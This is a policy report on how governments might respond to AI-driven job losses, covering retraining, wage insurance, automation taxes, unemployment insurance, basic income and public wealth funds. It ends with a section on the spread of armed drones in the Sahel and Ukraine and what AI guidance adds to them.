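Programmes have done better when they train people for specific jobs that employers need to fill. WorkAdvance, which several American organisations ran in the 2010s, screened applicants, trained them for jobs in fields like information technology and health care, and then helped them find work and advance. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of WorkAdvance and similar programmes and found lasting earnings gains of more than a tenth. The gains came largely from better-paid jobs, and only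 partly from more people being in work. Because the programmes screened applicants, it is hard to know how a less selected group would do. The WorkAdvance site with the strongest results trained people for IT support, work that AI now does well. Even a programme that works closely with employers can therefore prepare people for jobs that are about to become scarcer.

The longest American effort to help a specific group of displaced workers was Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered training and extra benefits to people who lost their jobs to imports. The think tank Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) traces its history. Congress created TAA in 1962, but applicants had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and officials approved none of the 26 applications in the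 first six years. Congress later loosened the rules. Officials approved 81% of applications in 1980, but the rate fell below 15% in 1981 and 1982 after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

Even in better years, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was far too small. The economists Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimate that the United States lost up to 2 million jobs to Chinese imports in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year. At that rate, it would have taken about fifteen years to cover 2 million people. Fewer than 50,000 workers a year began training. Those who qualified for TAA often waited months or years for help.

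Evaluators disagree about how much TAA helped the people it reached. A 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much income while training that the study put the net cost to society at $53,802 per person. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman found a much larger benefit. Applications were assigned to government investigators largely by luck, and some investigators approved far more than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not get help. Those who retrained gave up about $10,000 while in training but earned $50,000 more over ten years. Hyman's comparison is fairer and covers a longer period, but it measures the effect only for borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would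 reject.

Proof would be even harder under a TAA for AI. Customs officers can count imports, but nobody can easily tell whether a company cut a job because of AI, high interest rates or poor sales. Equitable Growth therefore recommends better support for all displaced workers, whatever the cause, and automatic eligibility for any extra help for workers in high-risk occupations.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. US Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for workers over 50, which paid half of the gap, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $45,000 a year to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year for two years. Unlike unemployment benefit, wage insurance rewards people for taking a job quickly.

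Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested this scheme by comparing workers just above and just below the age limit, who should otherwise be much alike. As Equitable Growth reports, eligibility raised workers' probability of having a job by 8% to 17% in the two years after they lost their old one. This effect then faded to zero, but eligible workers earned $18,000 more in total over four years. The scheme also brought in more revenue than it cost.

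Results elsewhere were poorer. A Canadian scheme offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues (1999) tested it in a randomised trial and found only a small, short-lived rise in full-time employment. In Germany, few people claimed a similar supplement for the over-50s, and evaluators found no clear effect on employment. Wage insurance is promising, but the best evidence comes from Americans of about fifty who lost their jobs to trade, and it may not apply to a thirty-year-old programmer.

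### Changing the employer's choice

A tax on automation makes it less profitable to replace people. Beraja and Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* (2024) that a temporary tax can also make the economy more efficient, even if the government does not want to redistribute income. Their argument counters the usual objection that such a tax makes the economy poorer by keeping people in work that machines could do more cheaply.

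This argument for taxing automation depends on two difficulties for displaced workers. Finding or training for new work takes time, and banks rarely lend much to people without jobs. Suppose a displaced worker has $15,000 to live on this year but expects to earn $40,000 next year. The worker might be willing to repay $1,500 next year for $1,000 now, but nobody offers the loan. A firm that can borrow at 5% will accept a project that costs $1,000 now and returns $1,100 next year. If the worker bore the cost and received the return, the project would be a bad deal, because $1,100 next year is worth only $733 to the worker today. Automation tends to bring losses to displaced workers early and gains to the economy later. Firms ignore how badly those workers need money in the meantime, so they automate too fast. If workers could borrow freely or change occupation at once, this reason for a tax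 would disappear.

Lehr and Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Gradualism* (2022), which recommends taxing a new technology temporarily and phasing out the tax as workers change occupations. Workers in their model can leave a declining occupation only slowly, so a sudden change traps many of them on falling wages. The tax slows the change and gives more of them time to leave. Generous support for displaced workers weakens the case for the tax, because they lose less during the transition.

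The faster AI gets cheaper, the less time a tax on it delays automation. Suppose a firm automates a job as soon as AI costs less than the worker. A tax at rate *t* on the AI delays automation until the pre-tax price has fallen by a further factor of 1 + *t*. If the price falls by a share *d* each year, the delay in years is ln(1 + *t*) ÷ −ln(1 − *d*).

| Yearly fall in the price of AI | Delay from a 3% tax | Delay from a 25% tax |
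|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 months | 25 months |
| 30% | 1 month | 7.5 months |
| 50% | 2 weeks | 4 months |

A tax that would have delayed industrial robots by two years may delay software by only a few months. If a firm is holding off on AI because the quality is too low, the tax may make no difference, since the firm will pay it once the software is good enough. Lü Guoquan of China's official trade union federation has pointed to foreign levies of 0.5% to 3% as a model for funding unemployment benefits. According to Stephen G., Lü also cited limits on replacing more than 30% of the workers in a single position. Such a limit would still apply however cheap AI became, though firms might get around it by redefining positions.

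A retention credit pays firms to keep workers instead of taxing them for automating, but most of the money goes to jobs that were never at risk. Suppose a government pays $5,000 for each worker a firm keeps, and a firm with 1,000 workers that had planned to cut 50 now cuts only 30. The government pays $4.85 million for the 970 remaining workers to save 20 jobs, or $242,500 per job saved. It could pay only for jobs at risk, but it would have to identify them, and firms would have a reason to exaggerate the risk.

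Firms that slow automation alone also lose business. A rival that automates can charge less, and if it takes the cautious firm's customers, that firm's workers lose their jobs anyway. Xu Tianchen, an economist at the Economist Intelligence Unit, says in 联合早报's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* that if every firm uses AI to cut costs, total demand may fall because workers have less to spend. Each firm would then benefit if the others held back, but has little reason to hold back alone.

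A national rule solves this problem among domestic firms, but not when the work can move abroad. It can slow automation much more effectively in hospitals, schools and local government, whose customers cannot easily go elsewhere, than in translation or programming. A government could tax imported services that use AI, but it would struggle to find out how a foreign firm produced a translation. Friedman points to the same conflict in China, where leaders want to dominate the AI industry but worry when firms use AI to replace workers.

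### People whom no employer hired

The payroll data suggest that young Americans have lost ground mainly because employers hire fewer of them. Dismissal law, notice and short-time work don't help people who were never hired, and wage insurance has no earlier wage to insure. Strict dismissal rules may even reduce hiring. Thorbecke warns that firms may hesitate to create jobs they cannot easily cut, which would widen the divide between protected employees and people looking for work. In China, 18% of non-students aged 16 to 24 were unemployed in September 2026, compared with 5.2% of the urban workforce. The gap has many causes besides AI, but it shows that young jobseekers would suffer if the rulings made employers more cautious about hiring.

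A tax on AI could help people without work experience, since it affects whether firms use AI or hire a new employee, as well as whether they dismiss an existing one. Sectoral training can also take these people. China has tried to increase hiring directly, and some regions require state-owned enterprises to fill at least half of their vacancies with recent graduates. Such jobs may not last. Stephen G. quotes someone whose company has to hire hundreds of graduates it does not need, most of whom are gone within a year. He also cites 2023 research in which economists found that employment rose when firms received government subsidies, but that the gains reversed a year later.

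### If there is no other job

Training, wage insurance and temporarily slowing automation all depend on displaced workers eventually finding other work. Displaced coal workers did so in Wuhai, a city in Inner Mongolia. Between 2016 and 2020 the Chinese government committed 100 billion yuan to an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers, or about 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. Wuhai also attracted new businesses, and by 2020 its chemical industry employed more people than its mines. Stephen G. doubts that China could repeat this for workers displaced by AI, because local governments are now deep in debt and nobody knows which industries would hire them.

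AI Frontiers is sure that there will be other jobs in the near term, though not necessarily good or accessible ones. With American unemployment at 4%, this is reasonable for now. Chen Bo, an economist at the National University of Singapore, expects a lag, because new technology often replaces workers faster than it creates new industries. Since nobody can predict those industries, Chen thinks governments can do more by slowing the replacement. That would keep people in work until the new jobs arrive, provided they do arrive and AI cannot do them too.

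Korinek and Suh's simulations show that slowing automation would bring a lasting benefit where wages collapse only because investment has not kept up with a burst of automation. Spreading the same automation over more years could then make the collapse smaller or prevent it, as long as the slowdown did not also hold back investment. If machines can do every task within five years, wages would collapse for good after about three, so a worker who began a two-year course at the start would have about one year to use the new skill.

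## Safeguards that replace lost wages

Income safeguards prevent the poverty that would otherwise follow when people lose their jobs or never find one, but they do not prevent unemployment itself. A country could have 15% unemployment for years and very little poverty if someone paid for the safeguards. The main options differ in who would pay and how soon the money could arrive.

| Safeguard | Who pays | Who receives | How soon |
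|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Employers, through a payroll tax | Laid-off workers with recent earnings | Weeks, or months for emergency extensions |
| Basic income | Taxpayers | Everyone | Weeks after a law passes |
| Capital accounts | The government, perhaps also AI companies | Account holders, so far children | Decades |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, lenders or companies that hand over shares | The public, through dividends or public spending | Years to decades |

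### Unemployment insurance

Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance within federal rules. To qualify, people must usually have lost a job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over roughly the past year, and be looking for work. Benefits typically replace 35% to 55% of lost wages, often for 26 weeks or less, according to *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (Cramer and Nunn, 2026). The Census Bureau puts the average government payment in 2024 at $1,015 a month.

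Most unemployed Americans don't receive unemployment benefits. Cramer and Nunn found that in the median state only 23% received them in 2024. Some of the others had quit their jobs, worked too little to qualify or used up their weeks of benefits. Others never applied, because of the hassle or because they thought they didn't qualify. The number of recipients also doesn't always rise with unemployment. NELP (2026), a group that campaigns for workers' rights, reports that Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4% to 4.3% during 2025 while the number of people drawing benefits fell by 12.8%.

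Unemployment insurance also excludes freelancers and almost everyone looking for a first job, as Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* points out. The payroll data suggest that AI has so far mainly hurt young people whom firms did not hire, and the insurance does little for them. One proposal is a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly benefit for people who are looking for work but do not qualify for insurance.

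Since 1970, a programme called Extended Benefits has offered another 13 to 20 weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment. Its standard trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the number of people claiming benefits divided by the number of jobs the insurance covers. A state's rate must be at least 5% and at least 120% of its average at the same time of year in the previous two years. The rate is usually very low because so few unemployed people claim. FRED's *Insured Unemployment Rate* (2026) gives a national figure of 1.2% for May 2026, so claims would have to roughly quadruple to reach 5%. The 120% condition is a bigger problem when job losses last, because a rate that rises and stays high is no longer above its recent average after about two years, and the extension ends. States can adopt other triggers, but Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough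 in the AI Era* reports that Congress has had to pass temporary expansions nine times.

The largest expansion of unemployment insurance came in the pandemic, when Congress temporarily included the self-employed and gig workers. The share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88% nationally, though it was only 25% in Florida. Many states' old computer systems were overwhelmed by the claims and took months to handle the emergency extensions, according to an economic policy framework from the AI developer Anthropic (2026). GAO's *Unemployment Insurance*, a report by Congress's auditors, estimates that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all the benefits paid. By May 2023 states had reported recovering about $1.2 billion of it. Unemployment insurance can therefore reach most of the unemployed in an emergency, but states would have to modernise their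 systems first to pay benefits quickly and without huge losses to fraud.

### Basic income

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It would reach people who have never had a job, and nobody would have to prove that AI took their work. The payments could start quickly. In spring 2020 the US government began sending one-off payments within three weeks of Congress approving them.

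A common objection to a basic income is that people would stop working. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) tested this with the research organisation OpenResearch in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. Two non-profit organisations in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 randomly selected people an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and had low incomes, and the larger payment raised average household income by about 40%. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has long argued that people may need some form of basic income if AI takes over their work.

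The people who received $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their incomes, excluding the payments, were about $1,800 a year lower, or 16 cents for each extra dollar they received. The reduction was 28 cents when the other adults in the household were included. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs. Their well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level.

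Smaller trials look more favourable. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a 2026 review from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 122 American pilots. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from over 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment, but the group campaigns for such payments and some of its evidence is self-reported. The OpenResearch trial deserves more weight than most because it was large, paid more in total and checked people's answers against employers' records. It suggests that a basic income moderately reduces work when jobs are available.

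The trial provides much less evidence about an economy without jobs. ACF, the federal agency for children and families, reports that 58% of the participants were employed at the start, and wages for low-paid workers rose quickly during the trial. If people can't find work, it hardly matters that a payment makes them slightly less keen to look. The trial also added $12,000 a year to an average household income of about $30,000, whereas someone with no wages would have to live on the $12,000. The 1,000 recipients, spread over 19 counties, were too few to affect rents or wages, and they did not have to pay for the scheme through higher taxes.

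An experiment in a refugee camp tested conditions closer to a world with few jobs. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, report that employment there improved people's well-being more than cash alone did. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to give up cash payments to keep working temporarily without pay. A basic income may prevent poverty but still leave people worse off than a job would.

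Cost is a bigger obstacle to a basic income than idleness. The United States has about 270 million adults, and the federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. Giving every adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, or 62% of that revenue. The net cost would be lower, since well-paid people would return their $12,000 in higher taxes. The government could also cancel existing benefits to help pay for it, but that would leave many poor and elderly people worse off. Even a basic income of $15,000 is less than two-thirds of the average Social Security pension, according to Dynan and colleagues.

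At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be looking for work. Paying $12,000 to each of them would cost $204 billion, a sixteenth of the cost of the universal scheme. The difference shrinks as more people lose their jobs, so the case for paying everyone is strongest if AI takes over most work.

### Capital accounts and public wealth funds

If AI moves income from wages to profits, governments could give people a share of the profits. The US government is putting $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year after inflation, this would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, roughly two weeks of typical full-time pay. An account would have to hold $300,000 to provide $12,000 a year at a 4% return. Funding such accounts for 270 million adults would cost $81 trillion, more than fifteen years of federal revenue. Investment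 accounts therefore won't help someone who loses a job in 2028 unless the government makes very large deposits.

A public wealth fund invests on everyone's behalf. Alaska set one up in 1976 with oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, which was $1,606 in 2019. A national fund to share the gains from AI would need another source of money. Dynan and colleagues consider taxes, borrowing (which amounts to betting on shares with debt) and a one-off tax that AI companies would pay in their own shares. The one-off tax would require a legal definition of an AI company. A fund that bought only publicly traded shares could also miss much of the gain, since many AI companies grow very valuable before they list on a stock exchange.

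Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, see these funds as insurance. The fund earns a modest return if AI stalls and a higher one if AI makes capital far more profitable, which is when revenue from wages weakens. Dynan and colleagues add that a later government can cut a tax rate more easily than it can give away shares, and that companies work hard to reduce their taxes but want to pay their shareholders. The main danger is that politicians would use the fund to favour particular companies.

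### Why AI could weaken tax revenue

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most countries in the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, tax labour considerably more than capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the richest fifth of Americans pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, but would pay only about 15% on extra capital income from AI. On $100 billion of that extra income, the government would collect about $15 billion, instead of the $25.9 billion it would collect at their average rate.

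Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a tax on wages could raise at most *s* ÷ (1 + *εs*) of the economy's output, where *s* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax. If *ε* is 0.5, a wage tax could raise up to 50% of output when labour receives two-thirds of income. When labour receives a tenth, the limit is 9.5%, and reaching it would require a tax rate of 95%. Output would have to grow more than fivefold for that 9.5% to be worth as much as the 50%.

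Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving from taxes on wages to taxes on consumption, because people who live off capital also pay them when they spend. Replacing all American taxes, federal and local, would require a rate of about 37.5%. A consumption tax could fail if AI systems eventually ran companies on their own and reinvested nearly everything they earned, because people would consume little of the output. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly, at about 4% a year in their simplest model.

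For now they oppose taxes on compute or robots because these discourage investment. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis. Beraja and Zorzi argue for taxing automation in order to slow it down, so a government has to decide whether it wants the tax mainly to raise revenue or to slow automation. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, denies that AI will reduce labour's share of income or destroy the tax base, and warns that higher taxes on capital would slow research and help China. If ITIF is right about labour's share, most of the revenue problem disappears.

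### Four scenarios for the federal budget

Dynan and colleagues estimate what AI could do to the US budget over thirty years if Congress didn't change its policies. Without any additional effect from AI, they expect federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP (the economy's yearly output) to 175%.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with 175% of GDP |
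|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points lower |
| 2. Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| 3. Job losses, with new jobs emerging | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| 4. Permanent job losses | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

Debt still rises in every scenario, to at least 126% of GDP. Greater inequality helps the budget because richer people pay higher tax rates. Most of the improvement, 30 of the 39 points in the first scenario, comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensioners, for example, would fall behind workers. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this happen, so part of the improvement may not occur.

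In the fourth scenario, GDP ends up 35% higher than it would have been without AI. AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the second scenario, but debt falls by no more than it does there, because all the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital. If the same income were a mix of wages and capital income, taxed at 25.9%, debt would end up 94 points lower, below today's level. How the government taxes the gains from AI therefore affects the debt about as much as the size of those gains.

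The unemployment rate in this scenario rises by only 2 percentage points, but another 4% of adults leave the labour force. The share of adults with a job falls by about five points, roughly as much as in the Great Recession, and does not recover. This is still far milder than Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which machines can do every task within five or twenty years.

Dynan and colleagues consider several responses to permanent job losses. The government could abolish payroll taxes, which would make workers about 15% cheaper to employ, or encourage earlier retirement and shorter working weeks. It could also create public jobs, as it did in the 1930s. They suggest jobs in child and elderly care, which needs little equipment and which many families can't afford. In a survey they cite, 39% of Americans preferred guaranteed public jobs in a world where machines do most work, and 31% preferred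 a basic income.

A basic income would be hard to fund even from the growth in this scenario. Taxing the extra output at 15% would raise about 5% of what GDP would have been without AI. Paying every adult $12,000 a year costs about 10% of GDP today. If the payment kept pace with the growth expected without AI, the tax would cover about half the cost. If the payment rose only with prices, the tax would cover most of the cost, but the revenue could not also be used to reduce the debt.

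Dynan and colleagues do not choose among these policies or say how likely each scenario is. They see a case for starting some on a small scale now, such as a wealth fund, or for passing laws that take effect automatically if unemployment or capital's share of income crosses a threshold. If governments wait until capital owners have received most of the gains, those owners may be powerful enough to block a response.

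### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's framework ties policies to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends wage insurance, training, tax credits for firms that keep workers, and capital accounts partly funded with shares in AI companies. The accounts would eventually cover all working-age adults, and the framework recommends starting them early because they need years to grow.

At about 10%, Anthropic would extend unemployment insurance automatically and pay a basic allowance to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job. It would also support government rules to slow displacement, as long as they applied to every firm.

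For unemployment beyond historical peaks, Anthropic suggests paying benefits for longer and gradually moving them towards the same amount for everyone, since it is hard to justify paying people according to their old wages for years. It lists a basic income, wealth funds, and taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as possibilities, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario." Amodei, its chief executive, has warned of 20% unemployment, which would be the highest since the 1930s.

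Anthropic sells the technology that may displace these workers, and taxpayers in general would pay for most of what it recommends at 5% and 10%. It says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but names no tax rate. It concedes more by supporting rules that could slow its sales, although it would want them only once unemployment reached the level of a severe recession.

The unemployment rate is also a poor trigger for safeguards against lasting job loss, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, 6% of workers would lose their place in the economy for good, yet the unemployment rate would rise only from today's 4% to about 6%. That is much closer to Anthropic's mildest case than to its middle one. Anthropic advises governments to watch labour-force participation, wages and labour's share of income as well, but sets no thresholds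 for them.

### Countries with no AI companies to tax

Only 52% of the world's people have any social protection, according to figures Anthropic cites. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek says the problem of replacing lost wages is "most severe for global income distribution". If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them, while the savings go to the bank and its AI supplier.

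A government in this position can still tax the AI services that its people buy, but the tax might raise little. If a country's 50 million adults each spent $50 a year on AI, a 15% sales tax would raise $375 million a year, or $7.50 per adult. The government could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, which would give its citizens part of the profits, but the countries with the weakest safety nets generally have the least money to invest.

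## Armed drones: how they spread, what AI adds, and what stops them

Suntzu expected terrorists with intelligent drones to be destabilising countries by early 2026. Terrorists do now attack with drones, every few days in West Africa. But people steer nearly all of these drones by remote control, so the attacks are much stronger evidence about cheap drones than about AI.

### What AI changes in an attack

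An attacker has to get a drone, arm it, steer it, find a target and hit it. AI makes little difference to the first step. Experts interviewed for *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) say that insurgents in West Africa buy ordinary commercial drones that smugglers bring into the desert. The drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Some groups also capture drones from government forces.

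Arming a drone doesn't depend much on AI either, because armed groups mostly use the kinds of explosives they already had. Chatbots may help them plan attacks or make propaganda, but Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* cites researchers who think AI makes existing tactics more efficient but has so far not supplied new weapons.

AI makes the most difference to steering. The pilot of a typical small attack drone watches its camera feed and sends commands by radio. If a jammer blocks the signal, the drone crashes or drifts away. A drone may also miss because its pilot is tired, frightened or badly trained (Breaking Defense, 2025). With AI guidance, a person picks the target on the screen and onboard software steers the drone to it, even if the radio link fails. In early Ukrainian versions, the software handled only the last 100 to 1,000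 metres. AI can also keep a drone flying when satellite navigation is unavailable (Council on Foreign Relations, *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*).

Small attack drones hit their targets 10–20% of the time without AI guidance and 70–80% of the time with it, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The figures come from interviews with dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers that the think tank CSIS conducted for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. At the midpoints of those ranges, each hit takes an average of 6.7 drones without AI guidance and 1.3 with it. If a drone costs $500 and AI guidance doubles the price, the cost per hit still falls from about $3,300 to $1,300.

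These figures are estimates from people at war, some of whom make the product, and they come from a front line where both sides jam constantly. AI guidance would add less where nobody jams. But The Decoder also attributes the higher hit rate to the lower need for skill, so AI guidance would still help unskilled pilots there.

AI guidance has spread quickly among Ukrainian forces. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. According to Trench Art, a military news site, short-range drones got AI targeting on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range winged drones followed in 2026.

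Software can also pick out vehicles or people in a drone's pictures. A drone that then attacks them without a person deciding on that attack is an autonomous weapon. CSIS found no such weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield in early 2025. More recent accounts differ. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies were now deploying autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. Vision of Humanity also describes systems there that select their own targets and cut the time to fire to as little as five seconds. Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say drones able to strike on their own have appeared only in select cases.

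Part of this disagreement is about words. A drone may steer itself to follow a truck that its pilot chose ten seconds earlier, but a person still decided to attack that truck. Outsiders can rarely tell from a video whether a person chose the target. The best-known possible case of an autonomous attack is from Libya in 2020, where forces allied with the government used drones that could attack without a link to an operator. A UN panel reported this in 2021 but did not say whether the drones had killed anyone without a person deciding to attack.

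AI could also let one person control many drones. In March 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group in northern Mali, sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Air defences stopped most of the first wave but not the second. News reports called this a swarm, but NATO reserves the word for drones that fly autonomously and communicate with each other (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026, *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*). Analysts cited in Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* consider AI-controlled swarms the likely next stage.

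AI may help armed groups sooner by improving their aim than by controlling swarms. Lyammouri and Milnes think that armed groups in the region are short of drones rather than skill, and software for controlling fifty drones doesn't help a group that owns ten. A group with 35 drones could expect about 5 hits at a hit rate of 15%, and about 26 at 75%.

### How far armed drones have spread

Some of the best records of insurgent drone attacks cover the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The most active group there is Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate. In its first known drone attack, in September 2023, it dropped two bombs on a rival militia, but neither exploded. Héni Nsaibia, an analyst at the conflict monitor ACLED, counts fewer than 10 armed drone strikes by JNIM in 2024 and around 80 in 2025 (comment in The Guardian's *Côte d'Ivoire wary of jihadist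 threat in north 10 years on*, 2026, reproduced by ACLED).

More recent ACLED data, which Corey-Boulet and colleagues obtained, put JNIM's total at 187 attacks from 2023 to mid-November 2026. That leaves a little under 100 for 2026, so the number of attacks is still rising, but much more slowly than in 2025.

JNIM's methods have improved less than one would expect from its numbers. The UN experts who monitor al-Qaeda and Islamic State reported in August 2026 that the group had the most advanced drones of any affiliate in the region, yet its attacks "remained rudimentary" (translated from the Spanish news agency Europa Press). It used modified commercial drones, usually to drop explosives rather than to crash into targets (one-way attacks). Lyammouri and Milnes likewise found that JNIM had shown no new capability for over a year. However, analysts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that it carried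 out more one-way attacks in 2026.

The FLA attacks less often but with more skill. ACLED attributes 48 of the region's attacks to it and its predecessors. An FLA spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained its members in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. Ukraine wants to hurt the Russian forces that support Mali's military government, but it denies supporting illegal armed groups. La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026) cites a CNN report that about fifteen Ukrainian specialists were working with the FLA. No source directly links JNIM to Ukrainian training, though it has fought alongside the FLA and the two groups could have shared what they knew.

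The UN monitors found no sign that JNIM or the region's Islamic State groups had used drone swarms or drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Lyammouri and Milnes say the FLA has had fibre-optic drones since July 2025. The findings are compatible because the UN team covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and the FLA belongs to neither.

Islamic State is further behind. Its West African branch, ISWAP, has carried out 15 drone attacks since 2024, by ACLED's count, and acquired about 35 commercial drones in February 2026. After Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the airport of Niger's capital in January 2026, a propaganda video showed fighters speaking a language more common around Lake Chad, where ISWAP is based. Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*, takes this as a possible sign that ISWAP's more experienced drone operators had helped.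 Islamic State has also sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its African branches.

Recorded drone strikes worldwide rose 115-fold between 2018 and 2025, and 565 armed groups carried out at least one, according to the 2026 Global Peace Index. These figures are a poor measure of terrorism because they include armies, and the war in Ukraine alone must account for a large share of the strikes.

Drones still cause a small share of the deaths in Africa's jihadist conflicts. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, an institute of the US Defense Department, counted over 23,800 deaths in a year, according to Europa Press. Aircraft and drones on all sides killed 5,980 of these people, about 80% of them in air strikes. That leaves about 1,200 deaths from drones, or 5% of the total.

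In richer countries, the concern is lone attackers and small cells. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, finds that Islamic State supporters and right-wing extremists increasingly try to use commercial drones. These drones can carry only small loads, but an attack could cause great fear. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, also find that domestic extremists are including drones in their plots after seeing them used in wars abroad. Such an attack would not by itself count as political destabilisation.

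### Whether drones have cost a government territory

Mali comes closest to Suntzu's prediction. In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM attacked across the country at the same time, and the government lost Kidal, an important northern town. Drones struck the station where the army controlled its own large drones, and nearby Malian and Russian positions. BISI's *JNIM and FLA Coordinate Attacks Across Mali* reports that the Africa Corps, the Russian force supporting the government, confirmed on 27 April that it had withdrawn from Kidal.

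Drones probably helped the militants a good deal. West African governments used to control the sky with jets and helicopters, and militants had few ways to reach an airfield. The security analyst Audu Bulama Bukarti, quoted in the BBC's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*, says drones make attacks cheaper and let militants hit military targets that were once harder to reach.

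But rebels held Kidal without armed drones for most of the decade before November 2023, when the army and Russian mercenaries took it. Reuters' *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says* reports that the UN monitors found a ransom of about $50 million played a key role in financing JNIM's part in the 2026 offensive. JNIM also has 7,000 to 8,000 fighters in the Sahel, and it can take ground with much older methods than drones. In ACLED's *Malian military losing against JNIM*, an analyst describes how the group finally emptied the village of Kouakourou, which it had first besieged in 2017, six years before its first drone attack. Lyammouri and Milnes trace the conflict to bad government, local grievances and disputes over who should rule.

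Drones have weakened Mali's government, but it might well have lost Kidal without them. AI played an even smaller part because pilots flew the drones, so Mali's losses don't count as destabilisation by AI. Suntzu was about right on when terrorists would have attack drones but has so far been wrong about how intelligent the drones would be.

### No-fly software, remote identification and import rules

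One technical safeguard is software that keeps a drone out of closed airspace. DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, built this into its products for about a decade. The software compared the drone's satellite position with a map and stopped it from flying near places such as major airports. In January 2025 DJI removed these limits in the United States. Its app now displays the aviation regulator's restricted zones and warns pilots who are about to enter one, but they can dismiss the warning and fly on. DJI had already made a similar change in much of Europe.

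DJI argued that responsibility belongs with the pilot, and that American regulators had never required it to block flights. The limits could also stop people with permission, such as rescue teams, from taking off. But a warning won't stop someone who means harm, and the change removed a barrier for careless pilots as well. The software still worked, but because it was voluntary, DJI alone could end it for millions of drones with an update.

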